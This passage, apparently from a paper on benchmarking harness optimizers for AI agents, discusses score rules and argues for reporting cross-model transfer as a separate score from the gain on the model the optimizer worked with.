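For a general benchmark, the pair with a generous cap seems best. A penalty makes more sense for a company that knows what a correct answer is worth to it. In either case, the optimizer should know the rule before it starts, because otherwise the benchmark would grade it on a goal it didn't have.

### Should transfer count toward the score?

Someone who deploys an agent usually runs it with one model and may want it fitted to that model as closely as possible. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that choosing a separate harness for each model raised the share of new tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, compared with using one harness for all models. Recovering deepseek-v4-flash's lost tool calls is good engineering for a company that uses that model, but a score that rewarded transfer to other models could discourage optimizers from making such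 repairs.

On the other hand, companies replace their models often, and an agent that stops working after an upgrade has to be optimized again. That matters little if the search costs \$5, but more if it is as expensive as a search on VeRO's terminal tasks. For these companies, the most relevant test is probably whether the gain carries over to the next release of the same model, which no HarnessOpt-Bench task isolates. The closest case, a move from gpt-5.4-mini to gpt-5.6-luna on GAIA, started from the stub.

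It therefore seems better to report transfer separately. The main score can measure the gain on the model the optimizer worked with, and a second score can measure the gain on unseen models alone. Benchmark designers who want optimizers to build portable agents could include transfer in the main score, but they should then tell the optimizers so and let them test on more than one model during the search.
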